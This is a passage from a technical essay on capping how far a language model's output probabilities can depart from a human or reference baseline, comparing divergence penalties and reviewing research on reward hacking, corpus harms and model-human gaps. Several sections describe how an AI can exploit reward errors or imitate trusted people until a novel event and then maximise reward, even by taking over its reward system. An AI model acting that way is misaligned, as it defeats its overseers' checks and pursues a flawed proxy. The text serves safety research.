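The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the AI's own outputs. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Because KL divergence is an average, a text with a huge density ratio adds little to it if the AI rarely produces that text, whereas a cap limits the ratio for every text.

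Two other measures lie between these. Chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio over the AI's outputs, minus 1. Because it doesn't take the logarithm, large ratios weigh far more heavily in it. Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D = log( Σ A(y | x)^α · H(y | x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, D becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

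To compare them, take some class of harmful texts that has probability p under the base distribution, and let a be the probability that the AI sends one of them. Each measure limits a as follows:

- Ratio cap M: a ≤ M · p
- Rényi divergence D of order α: a ≤ (e^D · p)^((α−1)/α)
- Chi-squared divergence C: a ≤ p + √(C · p · (1 − p))
- KL divergence K: a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

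The table gives the highest possible a when each measure allows the equivalent of 10 nats. For the cap, this means M = e^10, or about 22,000.

| Limit | p = 10^−6 | p = 10^−9 | p = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of e^10 | 0.022 | 0.000022 | 0.000000022 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, 10 nats (chi-squared about 22,000) | 0.15 | 0.0047 | 0.00015 |
| KL divergence, 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

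Under the cap, a harmful text that is a thousand times rarer among humans is also a thousand times rarer from the AI. Rarity gives little protection under the KL limit. A text that one pharmacist in a million would write could make up three quarters of the AI's replies, and a text that one in a trillion would write could make up more than a third.

Even with a KL budget of only 0.1 nats, the AI could send the one-in-a-million text in about 1.2% of its replies, which is 12,000 times the human rate. A density-ratio cap of e^0.1 would allow only 1.1 times the human rate. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

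These are worst cases, and an AI trained under a KL penalty may not come near them, but a guarantee has to cover them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit has a further weakness when the reference model merely predicts what a trusted agent would do.

### When a KL penalty does imply a cap

In one case a KL penalty leads to a strict cap. Without the penalty, a model trained for the highest expected reward would end up always writing the best-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the best possible policy under a penalty of weight b. This policy multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward / b), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one.

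The density ratio of a text is therefore exp(reward / b) / Z. The constant Z is the average of exp(reward / b) over the reference model's texts, so it cannot be smaller than exp(lowest reward / b). It follows that

density ratio ≤ exp((highest reward − lowest reward) / b)

If rewards run from 0 to 1, a weight b of 0.1 gives a cap of e^10, or about 22,000, and a cap of 100 requires a weight of about 0.22. A designer who knows the average reward of the reference model's texts can use a lower cap. Z is at least exp(average reward / b), so the range can start at the average instead of the minimum. With an average of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, the cap falls to e^5, or about 148.

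The cap holds for the ideal policy, but training only approximates that policy. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing the penalized reward amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the ideal policy. The training objective falls short of its maximum by b times that divergence, and rare texts add little to the divergence. Suppose a trained model matches the ideal policy except that one reply in 10,000 is a text the ideal policy would write once in 10^30 times. The model then sends that text 10^26 times as often as it should, but with b = 0.1 the mistake lowers the training objective by less than 0.001, which nobody would notice in the training statistics.

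### Heavy-tailed reward errors

If the reward has no upper limit, the density ratio may have no cap, even for the ideal policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty stops the AI from exploiting errors in such a reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the reward as the sum of a text's true value and an error.

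Whether a small KL divergence protects against errors in the reward depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises. City sizes and stock market returns are often described as heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, meaning the difference between reward and true value, and true value is light-tailed, such policies end up no better in true value than the reference model.

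Suppose, for example, that reward errors in human-written text exceed any threshold t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one text out of a billion. If the AI produces them in 1% of its texts, its average reward rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from human-written text is 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one text out of 100,000, the gain is at least as large, but the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. The density ratio of the texts with these errors rises from 10^7 to 10^13. With ever rarer and larger errors, the AI can keep this gain while the divergence approaches zero.

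A ratio cap blocks this strategy. The two-line proof holds for any non-negative quantity, including the size of an overestimate. Under a cap of 100, the average error in the example can't exceed about 7, its average over the worst 1% of texts.

The cap doesn't make the AI useful, though. Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection by threshold, in which the system returns a random text from those with a reward above t. This is a quantilizer whose fraction q shrinks as t rises. Suppose the error is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the selected texts falls back towards the average without selection as t rises, because the top-ranked texts are there because of their errors. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value without limit.

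Independence between errors and true value is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a normal distribution and errors affect only texts within one standard deviation of the average. As selection becomes stricter, these texts fill the top of the ranking. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected texts approaches 0, but it approaches 1 because selection favors the best of these texts. The example still shows that light-tailed errors alone don't ensure that stricter selection keeps raising true value.

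They then tested two small open reward models on 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on the random strings. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found some, but the chatbot would almost never write them. Writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails do not appear to have been a problem for these two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

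Many other policies also score well, and training may never find the low-divergence ones. Bounding the reward rules out these low-divergence policies entirely, in line with the exponential cap above, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with a clipped reward is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Chi-squared regularization

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. They assume only that the reward used in training, which they call a proxy, has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. Outside that behaviour, the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

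Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · C)) / r

where C is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. A quantilizer with cap M has C = M − 1, so the theorem can be applied to it directly. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed over human replies and r is 0.9.

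| Cap M | Proxy improvement | Guaranteed true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.67 | none |

Even with such a good proxy, the guarantee is strongest at a cap of about 5 and disappears at about 25. Higher caps may still improve the true reward, but we can't infer that they will from a correlation measured on ordinary replies.

In long tasks, the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of divergence. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy ends up in each situation, called its occupancy measure. In one test, they simulated diabetes patients and used a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its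 individual actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on individual actions can guarantee an improvement in general, for the same reason that a cap on how far each reply diverges can't control how far a whole conversation does.

The results of the glucose test support this. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. The best penalties on individual actions gave −73.4 with KL divergence and −74.8 with chi-squared, both slightly worse than no training. Penalties on the occupancy of situations and actions gave −48.9 with KL divergence and −47.6 with chi-squared.

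Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. For single replies, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations, so only the divergence varied. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for text. KL did slightly better in a simulated pandemic. The stronger argument for chi-squared is that it limits rare events more tightly, as the comparison of divergences shows.

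Nobody can calculate how often a policy reaches each situation in a complex task, so a penalty on occupancy has to rely on an estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this classifier had been trained too little, so the penalised policy still entered situations that the reference policy rarely or never reached. Training the classifier more greatly reduced such visits.

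Liu and colleagues also changed the objective so that the policy maximizes its performance under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies did better in the worst case than the original method's and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. In the pandemic and glucose tests, their classifier found no visits outside the reference policy's range, but they caution that it may have missed rare events. Christiano's evaluator Eva had the same limitation. This problem does not arise for a single reply, because both models' probabilities are available and their ratio can be computed.

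## Choosing the human baseline: evidence from text corpora

A ratio cap multiplies whatever harm the baseline already contains, so the designer has to choose real writers and measure what their words do. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thought this mattered more than how hard the system selects, because the worst weaknesses come from a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with. The main candidates are these:

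| Baseline | Harm it already contains | Useful text it makes rare |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | Pornography, fraud, propaganda, advice on self-harm | Specialist answers to specific questions |
| Replies to the same prompt | Whatever the people who chose to reply would write | Answers that most people don't know or keep to themselves |
| Vetted or expert writers | Honest mistakes and omissions | Anything outside the experts' field or habits |
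| Filtered corpora | Whatever the filter misses | Legitimate writing on the filtered topics |
| Text from before AI writing was common | The same harms as the web of that time | Anything about later events |
| Text of one narrow domain | The domain's typical errors | Everything else |

If a smaller baseline makes up a fraction s of a larger one, no text is more than 1/s times as common in the smaller one as in the larger. A cap of M on the smaller baseline therefore implies a cap of M/s on the larger. A designer who discards 8% of a corpus and sets a cap of 100 on the rest keeps harm within 109 times that of the whole corpus. But if pharmacists' replies make up a millionth of all web text, a cap of 100 on them implies a cap of only 100 million on the whole web. Harm measured on the whole web then gives no useful bound, so the designer has to measure harm again among pharmacists' replies.

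### Harmful text on the web

Most training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit foundation updates regularly. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned collections drawn from it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a language model classify a million pages from each of the three. They distinguished toxic pages, which promote or enact a harm, from topical ones, which merely discuss it, such as a news report on a riot. The toxic shares were as follows, with some pages counted under more than one type:

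| Type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Misinformation, conspiracy theories and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

With Common Crawl as the baseline, a density-ratio cap of 25 would allow an AI to write only toxic pages, and with C4, a cap of 48 would. General web text is therefore a poor baseline for harms this common, though it may still work for much rarer ones.

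The classifier also makes mistakes. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, it found 79% of the toxic pages but only 57% of those in the misinformation category, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. Up to about a third of the 491 pages were toxic, a far higher share than on the web at large, so false positives probably make up a larger share of the flagged pages in the web figures than in the test. The categories also depend on a page's intent, so a page that gives a wrong and potentially fatal dose by mistake would probably count as safe.

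Definitions affect these estimates at least as much as errors do. A 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages, ten to thirty times the share of toxic hate and violence that Mendu and colleagues found. The earlier audit relied on keywords, which also catch pages that discuss or condemn hatred. RealToxicityPrompts (2020) paired 100,000 prompts with toxicity scores from the automatic tool Perspective API, but it mainly covered hateful and sexual content. Perspective API detected only about half of the toxic pages among the 491 labelled ones.

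Counting pages also gives prolific writers more weight. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a Moscow-based disinformation network, Pravda, that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One such organization has the weight of millions of writers. It can raise the human probability of a false claim by repeating it, and the cap then lets the AI repeat the claim more often. Giving every writer equal weight would prevent this, but a web archive seldom shows who wrote a page.

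### What filtering removes

Removing harmful documents from the baseline lowers the ceiling on the AI's harm without changing the cap. Suppose a filter discards 8% of a corpus, including 99% of the documents of some harmful kind. Those documents become about 92 times rarer, which protects against them as much as cutting the cap from 92 to 1 would. If the filter catches all of them, the AI cannot produce one under any finite cap.

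Filters work best on topics with a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training text. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, sent such documents to a second classifier that judged their content. The keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents in that stage, and the second classifier cleared nearly half of them. Nearly half of what a keyword-only filter discards may therefore be harmless.

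O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the sensitive biology that came without answer choices. Their scores on unrelated knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall. The filtered models regained little of the missing knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology. A designer can therefore make one dangerous subject very rare in the baseline with little effect on other subjects, but people with legitimate questions about that subject, such as vaccine researchers, would get less help.

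However, the filtered models could answer the dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows no virology can still summarize a page of it. Once the prompt includes the dangerous information, a harmful reply may be common in the base distribution even if no document in the filtered corpus contains that information.

Filtering can also change the mix of harms. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxic shares of C4 and FineWeb to filters for hateful and sexual keywords. FineWeb has less than half of Common Crawl's share of toxic sexual pages, but nearly twice its share of pages promoting self-harm. This may be partly because FineWeb's quality filters remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else. The classifier was also least reliable for self-harm, where only 59% of the pages it flagged were correctly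 labeled. Still, a designer worried about suicide can't safely assume that the cleaner corpus is the safer baseline. Keyword filters may also remove pages on suicide prevention, which such a designer would most want to keep.

### AI-written text in the human baseline

AI text is also becoming more common on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and ran AI detectors on them. They used labelled texts and pages archived before 2022 to estimate the detectors' error rates, then corrected for those errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

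Suppose that 24% of a corpus comes from an AI capped at writing any given text 100 times as often as people do, and the rest comes from people. A harmful text could then be up to 0.76 + 0.24 · 100, or about 25, times as common in the corpus as in human writing. A new AI with a cap of 100 relative to that corpus could write the text about 2,500 times as often as people do. If this AI in turn supplied 24% of the next corpus, its successor could reach about 60,000 times the human rate. These worst cases assume that the earlier AI obeyed its cap. If it didn't, a cap relative to the corpus would place no finite limit on how much more often than people the new AI could write a harmful text.

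A designer can reduce the amount of AI text in the baseline by choosing sources carefully. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, AI had been used to write or edit 29.5% of pages on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. These figures include pages on which a person used AI only to correct the grammar, so the share of text that an AI composed is lower. They also seem to include some false positives, even after correction, because the estimates for 2019, when language models had written very little of the web, range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how widely linked the sites were. The increase since December 2021 is therefore more informative, and on .gov sites it is only 4.0 percentage points.

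The simplest way to keep AI-written text out of the human baseline is to use only text from before ChatGPT's public launch in November 2022. But a baseline of pharmacists' replies from 2021 can't include the name of a drug developed in 2024, so an AI whose density ratio to that baseline is capped can never mention the drug. Paying people to write new replies without AI help avoids this problem but yields far less text.

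### Experts and narrow domains

Experts replying to real questions are the closest match to the pharmacists in the earlier examples. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's chart. They turned 100 of these into test cases, which other specialists reviewed. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations, such as adding a test, or filled in missing details about the patient. This suggests that even expert replies often leave something out, though the 61% is not an error rate.

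Leaving something out can be dangerous. Three physicians rated the harm of taking and of not taking each possible action in each case, and doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of the cases. If the harm function counts only what a text tells the reader to do, it rates silence as perfectly safe, along with a friendly reply that doesn't tell the patient to go to hospital. If it also counts omissions, the experts' baseline harm goes up. If one specialist in ten forgets an urgent referral, a density-ratio cap of 10 would let the AI omit it every time.

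Raising the experts' skill doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers prompting a model to write as an "extremely capable" person. He expects better answers but also a higher chance of bad outcomes. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Laypeople hardly ever write anything so dangerous, because they don't know how.

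Another advantage of a narrow domain is that somebody may already keep records of harm, as hospitals do. Good replies are also more common in it. A sound answer about a kidney patient's diet is very rare on the web as a whole but ordinary among kidney specialists, so a small cap still lets the AI give it reliably. But the experts' habits limit the AI even where the experts are mistaken. If kidney specialists hardly ever mention a new treatment, the AI can hardly ever mention it either.

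### The conditioning problem

The proof uses the probability of each reply given the prompt, and for some prompts the people who reply are an unusual group. Most pharmacists would refuse to tell a stranger how much of a drug is lethal, or wouldn't reply at all. The few who name a dose may be the least careful in the profession. A corpus of written replies includes their answers but omits the pharmacists who stayed silent.

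For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. People's replies agreed with 42% of the offensive comments before them but with only 13% of the inoffensive ones. In an automated analysis of 5 million threads, agreement was again about three times as likely after an offensive comment. The researchers suggest that users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. This is plausible but untested, since the data don't include readers who disagreed but didn't reply. Individual crowd workers often disagreed about whether a reply expressed agreement, although their combined labels closely matched those of an in-house annotator.

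The difference is smaller for toxic replies. According to *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024), 27.9% of replies to toxic Reddit comments were toxic, compared with 19.3% of replies to other comments. With either kind of reply as the baseline, a cap of 6 would allow every AI reply to be toxic.

One remedy is to count silence as a reply. Suppose 10,000 pharmacists see the question about the lethal dose, ten name the dose, ten send the number of a crisis line, and the rest don't respond. Half of the written replies are then harmful, and any cap of 2 or more lets the AI always name the dose. If silence counts, harmful replies make up 0.1% of the total, and a cap of 100 lets the AI name the dose at most 10% of the time. But the cap also lets the AI give the crisis line number at most 10% of the time, so it has to stay silent at least 80% of the time. On a forum where five of 10,000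 readers answer an ordinary question, this rule would make the AI ignore almost everyone. The rule works better for a panel of pharmacists on duty, who have to respond to every question but may refuse to answer.

Another remedy is to measure harm over all human text, regardless of prompt, but this makes the guarantee extremely weak. Carey pointed out in a forum post that a prompted language model can be seen as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. The model in effect picks only from human documents that begin with the prompt. If one document in 100 million begins that way, the density ratio relative to all documents is 100 million. Even if only one human document in a million is harmful, every document that begins with this prompt could be harmful, so the overall average sets no limit on the harm that follows the prompt.

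The designer could instead cap each reply relative to how often people write it in reply to anything. A reply that states a lethal dose then stays rare even if someone asks for one, but so does every specific answer. Suppose 10% of pharmacists give a certain answer to a question that makes up one millionth of all questions, and nobody gives that answer to any other question. If the cap is 100 times the human frequency, the AI could give that answer only once in every 100,000 times it was asked the question. It would have to rely on phrases that people use everywhere. "Yes, that's fine" is common and usually harmless, but it could be fatal as a reply to someone who asks about mixing two drugs. The relevant baseline harm is therefore the harm that ordinary phrases would do if sent in reply to this prompt.

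A compromise is to pool similar prompts, such as all questions about doses. If requests for a lethal dose make up 1% of these questions, and pharmacists name that dose only when asked for it, pooling makes the dangerous reply 100 times rarer in the baseline. Good answers that fit only one question also become rarer, especially if that question is uncommon in the pool.

### Where the randomness comes from

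A quantilizer needs a range of replies to choose from, which seems to depend on human writers being hard to predict. If a predictor could foresee every word a particular pharmacist would write in reply to a given question, the base distribution for that pharmacist would give that reply a probability of 100%, and a quantilizer would return it whatever the value of q. If the predictor is worse, the spread of its guesses may reflect its errors more than how the pharmacist writes.

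One reply is that the spread can come from a population. A thousand pharmacists who are each perfectly predictable can still give up to a thousand different replies, because the prompt doesn't determine which of them will answer. Selecting the best 1% then means imitating the ten pharmacists with the best replies. The guarantee is relative to the whole population, so if three of the thousand are reckless, a cap of 100 on the density ratio lets the AI write as they do up to 30% of the time.

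The spread of replies can also come from what a single writer happens to think of. People often fail to make a good suggestion only because it didn't occur to them. A predictor could imitate this by slightly varying circumstances such as the order in which the writer sees the options, the temperature of the room, or a few random words the writer has just read. The base distribution is then the mix of replies across these variations. If the writer is trustworthy, this avoids the reckless members of a population, but it gives a narrower range of replies.

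Some variations would spoil the advice. Changing the temperature of the room makes no sense if the question is whether to wear a jacket, and making the writer tired or angry could produce replies the writer would regret. The designer therefore has to choose variations that don't impair the writer's judgement. Asking the writer to choose at random wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to decide which replies to include.

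Quantilizing is still possible with a perfect predictor, but the designer has to decide how much information about the writer to give it. If the designer specifies only that the writer is a pharmacist, the baseline is the distribution of replies across pharmacists. Each further detail, such as the writer's name or mood, narrows the range of replies and ties the guarantee more closely to how one person would write on a particular day.

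### Why average harm is hard to measure

Rare severe cases can dominate a baseline's average harm, even when the baseline is well chosen. Suppose that out of a million human replies, 1,000 do harm 1, one does harm 100,000, and the rest do none. The average harm is 0.101. A random sample of 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of missing the worst one, in which case the sample average is about 0.001. That estimate, and any ceiling that relies on it, would be about a hundred times too low.

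If reviewers found no incidents in 4,356 consultations, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,450. With the density ratio capped at 100, the upper bound on the AI's incident rate would then be about 7%. To show that the human rate is below one in a million, reviewers would need about three million replies with no incidents. Wu and colleagues similarly note that experts who review samples can judge the cases they see but can't systematically detect rare, severe failures. Altemir Marinas and colleagues address this by indexing entire training collections instead of sampling them. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of text in four languages and can search it in less than two seconds. Such searches find every copy of a known phrase, but they miss harms that nobody thought to search for.

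Reviewers also disagree about severity. In the medical study, the three physicians' ratings of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions fell within a three-point range on a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. But Wu and colleagues describe judgements of severe harm as inherently noisy, and they counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did. This rule reduces false alarms, which matter most when real cases are rare. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as severe would report 1,000 severe cases per million replies where there may be only one. But if each physician independently recognizes a truly severe harm 80% of the time, the rule would miss about half of them, and undercounting is the more dangerous mistake when setting a safety ceiling.

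Harm also depends on the readers, and a corpus doesn't show who they are or how many there are. On r/RoastMe, a Reddit forum where people post photos of themselves and ask to be insulted, the insults get toxicity scores much like those of insults nobody asked for. Corpus studies count pages, but some pages have far more readers than others. In the sample that Visokay and colleagues used, the most widely linked sites held 4.2% of the pages, but a reader following links at random would spend 30.2% of the time there. A dangerous page on one of these sites could do more harm than thousands of similar pages that nobody visits, but a page count gives every page the same weight.

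## Using a trained model in place of human writers

Nobody can compute how likely a human writer is to give a particular reply, so working systems cap the density ratio relative to a reference model trained on human text. The cap limits how far the AI departs from the reference model, but the reference model's probabilities may differ from those of human writers by any factor, and ordinary training does little to prevent this.

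### The gap between the model and people

Write R(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives reply y to prompt x. The AI's ratio to human writers is then a product:

A(y | x) / H(y | x) = [A(y | x) / R(y | x)] · [R(y | x) / H(y | x)]

The designer can compute A/R for any reply and cap it at M. If R/H never exceeded some number C, the AI would never send a reply more than M · C times as often as people do. But R/H is unknown and may be very large for replies that people rarely write. Suppose pharmacists would give a dangerous reply once in a billion replies and the model would give it once in 10,000. If M is 100, the AI could give it 1% of the time, ten million times as often as pharmacists would.

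The two-line proof still works with R in place of H, but it then limits the AI's expected harm to M times the average harm of the model's text. A designer could try to measure that average by sampling from the model. The bound loses much of its appeal, though, because a newly trained model has no long record of complaints and court cases. Reviewers would have to predict how readers would react to its replies.

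### What training controls

Developers train a language model to give human text as much probability as possible by minimizing the average of −log R(y | x) over replies that people wrote. Apart from a constant, this loss is the KL divergence from human writers to the model, which is the average of log(H/R) over human replies and so leaves out any reply that nobody writes.

Omitting human text therefore raises the loss far more than adding text no human would write. Suppose pharmacists give some reply 1% of the time and the model gives it once in 10 billion times. This adds about 0.18 nats to the loss. Now suppose the model matches pharmacists except that it puts a total probability of 1 in 10,000 on replies no pharmacist would write. R/H is infinite for those replies, but every human reply loses only 0.01% of its probability, which adds 0.0001 nats to the loss. Nobody would notice the difference,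 since a 200-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 139 nats.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses something that training does control, the share of human text that people write at least N times as often as the model does. If the KL divergence from people to the model is 1 nat, at most 10% of human text can be more than about 60,000 times rarer in the model. The paper proves that next-token training can shrink this share faster than the KL divergence would suggest. This helps usefulness, since best-of-n can only find good replies that the model sometimes produces. But these results limit H/R, whereas a safety guarantee needs a limit on R/H, which is how many times more often the model writes a text than people do. The paper also notes that neither the KL divergence nor this share can be estimated in general, because the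 distribution behind the data is unknown.

Researchers can measure R/H if they replace human writers with a source whose probabilities they know. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language. They then trained other models on samples of that language and compared the probabilities. The new models gave too little probability to genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and too much to sentences garbled by repeated random edits. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off. Overestimating garbled text is less alarming than overestimating fluent bad advice would be, because garbled text seldom persuades anyone. The task was also easier than learning from people, since the source was itself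 a language model.

### How closely models match human variation

On real text, newer models seem to match human writing better at the unlikely end of their distributions. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPT-125m, a small model from 2022, gives too much weight to tokens unlike human writing in the bottom 5% of its distribution. The effect was much weaker in newer models. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, and found that people chose unlikely tokens about as often as the models predicted. One rule discarded tokens with 4% of the models' probability, and people had used those tokens 4.2% of the time. However, such totals can agree even if people never write half of the discarded tokens and write the others twice as often as predicted.

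Many systems discard unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until they make up a set share of the probability, such as 90%, and drops the rest. This stops the reference model from producing many replies that people wouldn't write, but also many that they would. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that common settings would have excluded 8–18% of the tokens people chose. If each token had an independent 8% chance of being excluded, only about 1 in 4,000 human replies of 100 tokens would survive intact, though they caution that exclusions can depend on one another. Discarding tokens also raises the probability of those that remain. Keeping 90% at each step multiplies a surviving token's probability by up to 1.11, and a surviving 100-token reply's probability by up to about 38,000.

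Other studies compare whole distributions of next words using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of words. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used a dataset of about 40 people's guesses of the next word at each of 2,687 points in English passages. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average, partly by chance because each half was small. The distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM, and 0.76 for ChatGPT. GPT-2 performed worst at points where many different words could follow.

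Judging by ChatGPT's score, a model seems to be a better substitute for human writers before RLHF than after. These models are old now, though, and predicting the next word isn't quite the same as writing. Ilia and Aziz suspect that models reproduce human variety poorly because they seldom see several continuations of the same passage. *Learning to vary* (2025) takes up this idea by training models on several human answers for each context.

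Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the Pythia models' next-token predictions with counts of what followed each phrase in their training text. For 20% of a sample of phrases spread across lengths and frequencies, the distance between the two was at most 0.0056. For many other phrases, it was large. Some of this difference is noise, because a phrase that occurs once has only one recorded continuation. But the models also did poorly on frequent phrases with many possible continuations, for which the counts are reliable.

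Even a distance of 0.0056 does not bound the density ratio between model and human text. If the model put 0.56% of its probability at each step on tokens that no human would write there, about two thirds of its 200-token replies would contain at least one such token, which would make their ratio infinite.

### How a reward-seeking AI can exploit the gap

Cohen and colleagues study what happens when an AI seeks reward while staying close to a model of trusted people. They point out that KL divergence lacks a triangle inequality, so two distributions can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose trusted people never take some action, a model of them takes it 0.5% of the time, and the AI copies the model exactly. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats from people to the model, zero from the AI to the model, and infinite from the AI to people. A strict cap on the ratio of the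 AI's probabilities to the model's doesn't prevent this, even at M = 1.

The main theorem concerns an idealized learner that treats every computer program as a possible description of how people behave. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^−L, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The learner raises the weight of programs that predict well and uses the weights to average the programs' predictions. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, is far too demanding for any real computer.

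The proof uses events that have never happened before. Any program that predicts pharmacists well can be extended with an instruction to do whatever earns the most reward from the billionth question onwards. The extra code, which is Δ bits long, has to describe the event, the reward, a search for good actions, and how close to the maximum the reward should come. The longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the billionth question, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. Every program has a counterpart like this, so the learner always assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ to pharmacists becoming reward maximizers at that point.

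An AI can exploit this by imitating pharmacists until the event and maximizing reward from then on. The total KL divergence is at most Δ bits, however long the AI keeps maximizing reward and however trustworthy the pharmacists were. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect, so a nearly maximal reward is a bad sign. An AI might, for example, reach it by taking control of the system that gives the reward.

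More training data helps very slowly. As more events become familiar, the simplest new event takes longer to describe, but a short description such as "the billionth question" can still refer to something that may be years away. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

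### Whether a strict cap survives

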